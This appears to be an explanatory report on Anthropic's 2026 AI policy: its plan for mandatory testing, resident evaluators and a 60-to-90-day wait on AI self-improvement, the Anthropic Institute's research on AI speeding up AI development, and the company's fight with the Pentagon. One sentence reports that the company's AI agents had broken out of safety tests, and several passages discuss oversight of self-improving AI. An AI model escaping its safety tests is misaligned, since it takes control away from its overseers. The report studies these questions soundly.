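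Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could then block a model's release or stop a company's training run. Amodei asked for a defined administrative process so that officials could not make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with about the same access as employees. Parekh compared this to bank supervision, in which government examiners work on a bank's premises and check that it does what it claims. Evaluators inside a company can notice that staff have skipped a safety check, which they might miss if they saw a model only when the company handed it over.

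A waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. For a set time after training, a company could not use a new frontier model to improve the abilities of later models. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg.

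With a 90-day wait, a company could complete only about four rounds of self-improvement a year, however fast training became. A 60-day wait would allow about six. Regulators would have to decide which research counts as improving a model's abilities, since the same code can make a model both safer and more capable. A company could keep using its previous model during the wait.

The last part of the plan would "pace" the whole frontier. In September Amodei had suggested either limiting the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or blocking models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards. He now preferred the second option because it gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards. A qualified agency would decide. Parekh pointed out that, together with the power to stop training, this comes close to a licence to train, since the agency could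 act even if no harm was imminent. The October draft had required imminent harm.

| Subject | March 2026 | June to October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | "Transparency", without details | Outside tests and incident reports for the largest models | Assessment whenever training or internal use begins |
| Outside testing | Not in the list of priorities | Mandatory above a computing threshold | Mandatory for frontier models |
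| Evaluators inside companies | Not in the list | Anthropic agrees to host them voluntarily | Mandatory |
| Power to block | Not in the list | Release or use; in the leaked draft, only if the risk is imminent | Release and training |
| Self-improvement | Not in the list | Amodei calls for a slower pace | Wait of 60 to 90 days |
| State laws | A "clear" federal framework | Leaked draft overrides some | States may go further in most areas |

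Amodei also wrote that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic had wanted legal liability in California's 2024 bill, but the later SB 53 did not include it.

Anthropic adopted some of the plan voluntarily. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It also introduced its own waiting period of only 14 days, which does little to limit self-improvement because it would permit 26 rounds a year. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment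 that Anthropic might lengthen.

The plan had no bill or sponsor when Amodei published it, and its prospects were uncertain. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI's abilities but, unlike Amodei, gave the government no role in enforcing them. The main AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, when PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Senate Democrats were preparing a comprehensive AI bill for 2027. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, noted that the administration wants light regulation and might veto any such bill.

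### Would the rules protect Anthropic from competitors?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He had made the same accusation in 2025 over much milder rules. This time he argued that the plan's duties were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models. He said the plan did not work at all for the many small, customised models that businesses now use.

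The objection about customised models depends on how the law counts computing power. Suppose an insurance company adapts an existing model to handle claims, using a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into the original. A threshold that counts only the new training would exempt the insurer. If the threshold also counted the original training, it would cover large numbers of harmless models, and Sacks would be right. Amodei did not specify how to count in his June essay. His November plan covers "frontier" models, and an insurer's claims software is not one, so the objection seems weak unless Congress drafts the law badly.

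Sacks's argument is stronger on fixed costs. A small company training a frontier model would have to pay for tests, strong security and arrangements for resident evaluators, which would take a larger share of its budget than of Anthropic's. SB 53 addresses this by exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which Amodei cited in his reply to Sacks in 2025. A similar exemption in the federal law would protect most startups. A fixed threshold based on computing power would protect fewer of them each year, because more small companies would cross it as computing gets cheaper.

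Exemptions also carry safety risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. If Congress covered these models, it would burden many small developers, and some of the rules would not work on them. An agency can order Anthropic to withdraw a model that runs on computers Anthropic controls, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Developers who give their models away would probably have to satisfy the testers before release or not release at all. Anthropic does not distribute Claude this way, so such a rule would hurt some of its competitors without affecting its own business model.

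In Anthropic's own version, the waiting period applies only to a model that "advances the frontier". A similar national rule would slow whichever company was ahead and let the others catch up. Amodei describes American frontier developers as rarely more than a few months apart, so it would be odd for Anthropic to want this rule for commercial reasons.

Other critics suspect Anthropic's motives without making Sacks's argument about costs. Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some members of Congress saw the company's safety campaign as a disguised attempt to shut out competitors. He quoted James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat at the Center for European Policy Analysis: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." This is true of many regulations, including good ones, so it is a reason to examine each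 rule rather than reject them all.

Some of Anthropic's critics want stronger regulation but object to the company helping to design it. Noah (2026) argued in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that Trump was foolish to reject regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not be left to write it. Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objected that Amodei's September proposals relied on outside monitors with no power to punish, unlike bank examiners, who are backed by government penalties. Amodei's November plan meets much of that objection because it would let a public agency stop a company's training run.

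The leaked October draft is better evidence of capture than anything Sacks cited. A company can shape rules in its own interest by keeping them too light for itself as well as by making them too heavy for its competitors. A high bar for blocking a model, evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate, and the removal of some state laws would all have reduced the regulatory burden on Anthropic. Amodei's later proposals and the company's promise to revise the draft weaken the charge, but the revised text will be a better test of it than the essay.

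### The charge that Anthropic is racing

Anthropic also faces the opposite charge, that it is racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Scientific American reported that to some sceptics, the company's warnings look like a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the frontier while it keeps racing towards it. Karpf said in September that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers of AI, but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale, which went ahead in November.

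Anthropic has supplied much of the evidence for the charge. The Anthropic Institute wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which was speeding up its work, but that AI could not yet design its own successor without people and might never do so. According to Constantin, Anthropic had said by November that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its research.

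Some sceptics doubt the danger. Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". If he is right, Anthropic is exaggerating what it can build, which makes the charge that it is racing to build AI less damaging.

Amodei answered the accusation of racing in his November essay. He argued that careful companies reduce the total risk because their competitors copy them, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". For example, he said that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. Amodei admitted "a real tension" in this strategy, because Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He thought that the company had made many mistakes but that its record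 supported the strategy overall.

The September accord gives his argument some support, since the White House and the companies backed steps similar to the resident evaluators that Anthropic had already agreed to accept. But the accord is voluntary, and he has more reason than anyone to believe his own account of recruits. The argument also does not explain why Anthropic waits 14 days when he recommends at least 60. The Reuters report attributed the gap to pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands for new models. Amodei's case for a law rests on the same problem, since a company that waits alone falls behind the others.

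He also wrote about building AI safely, saying that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's own leaders would decide when that had happened.

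## How the Institute's research connects with the policy work

The Anthropic Institute supplies some of the evidence behind the company's policy demands, but on fewer subjects than the joint launch in March 2026 suggested. Anthropic cited its own economists when it asked for better data on jobs, and Amodei cited the Institute's study of how AI speeds up AI development. The Institute's research agenda includes no questions about chip exports or household energy bills, two of the policy team's stated priorities.

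Outsiders can trace links between the Institute's research and Anthropic's policy work through footnotes, acknowledgements, testimony and people who have worked on both. A shared subject is much weaker evidence, because Congress, the press and rival companies were all interested in jobs and cybersecurity in 2026, and Anthropic's lobbyists would probably have worked on those issues even without the Institute.

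### The formal division

In its March announcement, Anthropic made the Institute responsible for reporting what the company learns, and Public Policy responsible for the areas where the company has "defined priorities and perspectives". Formally, the Institute investigates open questions, while Public Policy argues for positions the company has already taken.

However, the Institute's purpose goes beyond reporting. Anthropic says on its mission page that the purpose is to "understand and shape the consequences of powerful AI systems". The economic research team promises "reliable data to guide policy" on its web page, *Economics*. Most think tanks want to influence policy, so this aim is not improper, but it makes the rules on independence more important.

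Anthropic published a research agenda for the Institute on 7 May 2026. Like the March announcement, it includes no rules on independence, on who may review findings before publication, or on staff who work for both teams. Anthropic may have such rules internally, but legislators can't rely on unpublished rules.

Anthropic drew up the agenda with its Long-Term Benefit Trust and "staff across Anthropic", which could include the policy team. Cuéllar, who now manages Anthropic's relations with governments, was still a trustee in May, so he belonged to the body that helped choose the Institute's questions. The trust's involvement may therefore be less of a safeguard than it appears, though how much he contributed is not public.

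Other senior people have worked on both research and policy. Clark moved from public policy to the Institute, and Heck, his successor, had been a spokesperson for the economic research. In June 2025 she discussed a new research programme with Semafor and suggested data sources for it, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*). She was running the policy team by the time Anthropic filed a lobbying report that named the bureau's budget.

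*The Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026) lists Heck, Clark and Amodei in its acknowledgements. They may have given detailed comments or done little more than approve publication. The 17 people Anthropic thanked for feedback on the Institute's largest study since its launch did not include Heck or any of the company's seven registered lobbyists.

### What the Institute has published

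The agenda has four parts: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, how people and AI systems behave in everyday use, and AI's role in AI research. Some of its questions are ordinary social science, such as how people become experts if AI takes over the junior jobs where they used to learn. Others are stranger, such as how to hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a sudden acceleration in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

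The agenda overlaps only partly with the five priorities that Anthropic gave its policy team. It covers model safety well, and its questions about surveillance bear on democratic leadership. Its closest link to export controls is a broad question about what determines a country's access to AI, and it does not mention data centre construction or electricity prices. Jobs take up much of the agenda but were not among the five priorities. Anthropic calls the agenda a living document, so the company may fill these gaps later.

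Anthropic's *Research* page listed 97 posts by the Institute's three teams in early December 2026. The Frontier Red Team had 39, Societal Impacts 30 and Economics 28. These counts include posts from before March, so they do not measure the Institute's output.

Many of the studies use records of what people do with Claude. The fifth Economic Index report, published on 24 March, drew on a million conversations from one week in February, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. People who had used Claude for at least six months got successful results more often than newer users, even when the researchers compared similar tasks, models and countries. Anthropic (2026) also found that people were using Claude for a wider range of purposes, which slightly lowered the average wage associated with the tasks. For another study, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 coding sessions by about 235,000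 people to learn whether those without formal coding experience could direct an AI agent through complex technical work.

The Societal Impacts team asked users what they wanted and feared from AI. Nearly 81,000 took part, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page. The participants were volunteers who already used Claude, so their hopes may differ from those of people who avoid AI.

The usage records have a similar limit because they cover only Anthropic's customers. If a large insurer moved its claims work from Claude to an OpenAI model, Anthropic's data would show a fall in automation even though the insurer was automating as much as before.

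### Jobs and official statistics

Anthropic's lobbying reports for the first two quarters of 2026 list several subjects that the Institute also studies. The table shows how the entries changed.

| Subject | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Workforce and economy; Economy of the Future Commission Act | The same, plus the Workforce Transparency Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
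| Official statistics | Budgets of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics | Federal budget, without naming either agency |
| Cybersecurity | Not named | "Cybersecurity"; two new bills on security and infrastructure |
| Control of AI development | Not named | "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" |

The three jobs bills would mostly produce information. The Economy of the Future Commission Act would set up a commission of legislators and industry leaders to send Congress two reports over 13 months on training, unemployment insurance and taxes, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Workforce Transparency Act would create a federal system to collect and publish data on how AI is used at work. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large employers to report layoffs and other job changes caused by AI.

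Senator Warner's office (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters of the Workforce Transparency Act in a summary of the bill. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also sponsors the commission bill, which he unveiled on the day Anthropic launched the Institute. Senator Warner's office (2026) published Microsoft's endorsement of that bill. Anthropic's filings don't show whether it supports the commission or the layoff reports.

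The best evidence that research informed these demands is in Anthropic's June policy paper, *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that it was one of two frameworks the company released that month. In it, Anthropic asked for more money for statistical agencies, lasting funds for surveys about AI, and reporting requirements for AI developers and other firms. The framework's footnotes cite the January Economic Index report and a paper on steering technological progress by Joseph Stiglitz and Anton Korinek, who had joined the Institute in March.

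Citations link the research to the framework, but the framework and the lobbying are linked only by similar subject matter. Anthropic lobbied on the statistical agencies' budgets in the first quarter, before it published the framework, which complicates any simple account of lobbyists acting on the Institute's discoveries. Anthropic was also linking research to policy before the Institute existed. In October 2025, its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* introduced a set of policy ideas with an Economic Index finding that users were increasingly handing whole tasks to Claude.

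Many legislators already wanted the better data on AI and jobs that Anthropic was pushing for. In a directive attached to the 2026 federal budget, Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on jobs. In the spring, nine senators from both parties urged the bureau and two other agencies to improve their data, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026).

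The policy work has also led to research. In July the company committed $200 million to outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects, including research on ideas from its own June framework. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) explains that the company needed more evidence on which of these ideas might work. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the $200 million could fund roughly 7 to 40 projects.

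Governments often propose policies before testing them. Outside institutions will run the trials, which may show that some of Anthropic's proposals fail. The fund also invites research on taxes on corporate profits, computing and automation, some of which Anthropic would have to pay. Still, a $200 million fund can make the company's preferred ideas among the best studied in the field, and legislators tend to favour policies backed by evidence.

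### Cybersecurity

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find security flaws in important software, falls within the Frontier Red Team's area of research. In the project's first weeks, the Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) later put the number that defenders had found with Claude at more than 33,000. According to Anthropic, people could no longer patch flaws as fast as the model found them.

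In the research agenda, Anthropic wrote that the Institute's analyses of cyber threats feed into initiatives like Project Glasswing, and gave this as an example of how research could change the way it releases technology. This example links the research to a product decision rather than to a demand on Congress.

In his June essay, Amodei cited Mythos Preview's cyber abilities as a reason to move from disclosure to mandatory testing. His argument depended on the kind of evidence that the Red Team gathers. But the model's abilities were widely known by then, and as chief executive he would have known about his company's main product without the Institute's help.

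The lobbying reports add little evidence of a connection. Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic added "Cybersecurity" to an existing entry on reliability, infrastructure and national security. It also listed the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act and the AI National Security Safeguards Act. The timing would fit a response to the Red Team's findings, but also a response to the Commerce Department, which restricted Anthropic's models in June, or to members of Congress who had read about Mythos in the news.

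A record of Red Team researchers briefing a committee or testifying before it would be stronger evidence. The absence of Institute researchers from the quarterly reports is only weak evidence that they don't meet officials, because a researcher can testify, or occasionally brief Senate staff, without having to register as a lobbyist.

The company has commercial reasons to publicise these findings. Each serious flaw that Claude finds supports the case for testing frontier models and also advertises Claude to organisations that need to protect their software.

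### AI that speeds up AI development

The closest connection between research and policy is in the Institute's work on AI that helps to build AI. On 4 June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which combines public benchmarks with records from inside the company. The study describes several kinds of evidence:

- **Code.** Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.
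- **Staff estimates.** In March the company polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.
- **Experiments with a fixed goal.** Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.
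- **Judgement.** The researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a person had gone off in an unhelpful direction. They showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64 percent of the time. The best model of November 2025 had scored 51 percent.

Anthropic was fairly open about the weaknesses of this evidence. It called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and it thought the staff estimates were somewhat high. The judgement test used only moments when people had chosen badly. In 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. These results suggest that Claude was already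 very good at running experiments but still much worse than a good researcher at deciding what to do next.

Outside Anthropic, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, examined what an eightfold rise in code implies about research. If an engineer spends half the week coding and half on meetings, reviews and planning, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, output could only double even if coding became instantaneous. An eightfold rise therefore means either that each piece of code now needs much less of the other work, or that much of the extra code is worth less.

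*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, questions the staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic had estimated that AI would have to help its staff about ten times more than it already did before overall progress doubled. Redwood guessed that making people's work about five times faster would be enough. If Redwood is right and the staff's estimate was accurate, Anthropic's progress should already have been close to doubling. Either the staff overestimated their productivity gain, or AI had a larger effect on progress than the company thought.

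In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report from February and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of problems such as the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the survey. The Institute did not produce that report, but its poll of 130 researchers is the same kind of evidence.

#### From the study to Amodei's demands

*When AI builds itself* contains both findings and policy positions. The Institute wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, and promised to help build systems to verify that developers had stopped. It also planned to organise talks with policymakers. Clark wanted legislators to know about self-improving AI before they heard about it elsewhere, and the company planned to engage them in the following months, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could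 soon help build its own successors* (2026). In *When AI builds itself*, the Institute did some of the work that Anthropic had assigned to Public Policy.

Amodei then linked to the study in his June essay on policy to support the statement that AI writes most of the code at "major AI companies". The study's figure for the share of code covers only Anthropic. The statement may well be true of other developers, but the example shows how a research finding can become broader when someone cites it to argue for legislation.

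In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Five days later the Institute published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which links to his essay and proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. By the first measure, Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

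Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, wrote that the measurements helped add detail to Amodei's plan. They would also be useful to a regulator, because nobody could enforce a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one without knowing what work the model does. Anthropic pointed out that computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify, which could make it an important means of control.

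The Institute could hardly have designed and carried out these measurements in five days. It had asked in May how to measure the speed of AI research, so it was probably working on the problem long before Amodei's essay. Still, the timing and the links between the two texts are good evidence that the Institute and Amodei planned them together, though they don't show what role Heck's team played. The lobbying report for the second quarter doesn't mention self-improvement, and its new entry on "Artificial Intelligence Oversight" is too broad to tell whether it covers the subject.

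Research on slowing AI also comes from other parts of the company, so the arguments Anthropic makes to legislators for slower development may not have originated in the Institute. In December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to compress text before the training that teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed using this measure to set shared limits on progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called it an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

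### Can a company study its own product?

The main objection to the Institute is that a company can mislead with accurate research by choosing what to study. Anthropic wants limits on self-improving AI, and the Institute measures how quickly AI is improving itself. Anthropic also wants strict limits on chip exports, but the Institute's agenda does not include studying whether those limits work. Such a study could embarrass the company, since DeepSeek's success is awkward for supporters of the controls. The omission may be innocent, because Anthropic has little private data on Chinese chip supplies. Either way, a legislator who relies on the Institute gets plenty of evidence on some of the company's demands and none on others.

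Anthropic's definition of success adds to the concern. One of the five goals in its *Public Benefit Report* is for AI safety to become "a universal practice backstopped by law". The Institute's researchers therefore work for an employer that judges itself partly by whether governments pass the kind of law it recommends. A university doesn't usually judge itself by whether a bill passes, though its economists may have strong views about the bill.

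Anthropic says on the Institute's mission page that the Institute can reveal "what only a frontier lab can see". This is true of much of the Institute's best material. Outside researchers could not have measured how much code Claude contributed to Anthropic's systems, or compared unreleased models on problems that Anthropic's engineers had faced at work. Without the Institute, the public would know less about self-improving AI, and the government would have less warning of it.

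But this argument for sharing the data does not show that the company should also choose the questions and write up the answers. Anthropic has partly accepted this point. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), it admitted that analyses by AI developers often answer the developers' questions instead of those of outside researchers. It also described a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's use. Anthropic collected the data for them, which protected users' privacy, and the groups analyzed it.

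The pilot is a better model than secrecy or purely internal research, but it is small, and outsiders still depend on Anthropic for access and correct data. An outside group is more likely to ask whether Claude harms people if its next study does not need the company's approval. Anthropic invited other researchers to express interest in future projects but has not given them a right to its data.

METR had more access to Anthropic than these groups did. From mid-August to late October 2026, it examined internal data and interviewed employees to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's work. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI. This supports the Institute's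 main claim, that AI is already speeding up AI development. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

The review also shows the limits of outside access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts. Readers can't check most of the evidence themselves, but a second opinion from people who saw it is still considerably better than relying on Anthropic alone.

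### Findings that were awkward for Anthropic

The Institute has published some findings that did not suit Anthropic, especially on jobs. It would have little credibility if it published only findings that did.

Amodei has warned that lasting job losses may be "an intrinsic property" of AI. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, reviewed 18 months of the company's economic research and found no significant effect on the American labour market so far. Fortune (2026) reported the contrast between Amodei's warning and McCrory's finding. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people. McCrory published his review only about six weeks after Anthropic asked governments to prepare for disruption, so the company evidently let its economist publish findings that complicated its chief executive's message.

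The two positions are compatible, because Amodei is mainly worried about future models. Earlier research from McCrory's team offers a reason for the delay. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), published in March, introduced "observed exposure", a measure that combines what AI could do in an occupation with what people actually use it for. Suppose AI could handle eight of an occupation's ten tasks, but people use it for only three. The potential exposure is 80 percent, but the observed exposure is at most about 30 percent, because the measure gives more weight to tasks that AI does by itself. The team found that actual use was far below what was possible, and that the US government expected slower growth through 2034 in occupations with higher observed exposure.

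*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) examined the company's own workforce. It found that junior posts made up a shrinking share of technical hiring, a change similar to the loss of entry-level jobs that Anthropic warns about. Over the same period, the company's use of AI agents grew rapidly. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

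These findings embarrassed Anthropic somewhat but probably lost it little business. McCrory's results reassure customers and weaken the case for taxing or restricting AI. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic's employees were producing more code and closing more sales, which would appeal to companies considering Claude. *When AI builds itself* helped critics who accuse Anthropic of racing, but it also presented Anthropic's products as the most advanced of their kind, five months before the company sold shares to the public.

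A harder test would be research suggesting that Anthropic should give up revenue. McCrory described something close to this at Harvard in September, when he said his team was trying to weigh the public harm from the company's decisions against its commercial interests. He wanted to find out whether Anthropic could steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said. If his team concludes that the harm a profitable use of Claude does to workers outweighs its benefits, the company will have to decide whether to publish that conclusion and whether to act on it.

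## Dealing with governments in dispute with the company

In 2026 the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic, the Commerce Department forced its two newest models offline, and regulators in Washington and Brussels began to ask how its AI agents had broken out of safety tests. Anthropic announced the expansion of its policy operation during the first of these disputes, so the later ones tested what the operation could do. The court records describe the work of the company's executives and lawyers in detail but contain much less about its policy staff and lobbyists.

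### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for purposes it forbids to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

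The Pentagon accepted these limits for about two years. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), Anthropic also supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. That changed when the department cleared rival models during the dispute.

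In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets by itself, given the consequences of a mistake. In the *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, published on 26 February, the company said it had offered to work with the department on making such systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of spying that existing law does not address. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have met its concern.

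Pentagon officials denied that the dispute was about killer robots or spying. They said a private company could not dictate how the government used technology in war, Allyn (2026) reported for NPR in *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later said, as an example, that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had a reasonable complaint, because an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in military decisions.

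Amodei did most of the negotiating himself, exchanging emails and draft contract language with Michael from 4 December to 4 March. The first documented involvement of a policy staff member was on 24 February, when Sarah Heck joined Amodei at a meeting with Hegseth. Heck became head of public policy about two weeks later.

Heck's account of the meeting is undisputed. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the department might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military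 and the second that it was essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The orders of 27 February and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs".

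A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under that order, a company that made army boots and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to stop using Claude or give up its military business.

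Neither man cited a law. In *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, Willkie Farr & Gallagher lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) told government contractors that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic went beyond the statute he was likely to use. They also wrote that designating an American company appeared to be unprecedented. The government had previously used the power against foreign firms such as Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei.

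Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. The designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. He also apologised for the tone of an internal post that had leaked to the press. He had written it within hours of the orders, calling some of the Pentagon's statements about its new deal with OpenAI "straight up lies".

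On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security in the memorandum justifying the designation. Either Michael was not being candid with one side, or the department was willing to sign a contract with a company it called a saboteur.

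### Two lawsuits and a new lobbying firm

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In federal district court in San Francisco, it challenged the orders of 27 February and the designation under a defence procurement law. It had to challenge the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

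Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm close to the Trump administration, the same day. Susie Wiles worked at the firm before she ran Trump's 2024 campaign and became his chief of staff. A company can sue an administration and hire lobbyists close to it at the same time, since a lawsuit can overturn an order while a lobbyist seeks a settlement that makes the lawsuit unnecessary. But no documented decision in the months that followed can be traced to Ballard's work. Anthropic had already hired three firms with Republican ties, including one that had a former assistant to Trump working for Anthropic, and they had not prevented the designation.

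Two days later, Anthropic announced its Washington office. Engadget's *Anthropic is opening an office in DC while battling Pentagon in court* said the company might first have to regain the government's acceptance. At 11:15 that night, Anthropic's lawyers filed an emergency motion asking the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

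The two courts reached opposite decisions. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the orders of 27 February and the designation challenged in her court. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude by lawful means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. It reasoned that a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company did not justify having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

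Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic answered that it was still focused on working productively with the government.

### The White House meeting of 17 April

The White House became friendlier in April, after Anthropic built a model that the government wanted. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses that model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find software flaws. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving outsiders access to the model. It also offered national security agencies free help securing software.

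Amodei met senior White House officials ten days later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reported that they discussed collaboration and how to balance innovation with safety. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said, "I have no idea." The White House called the meeting "introductory", although Anthropic's lobbyists had reported contacting the White House in the previous quarter.

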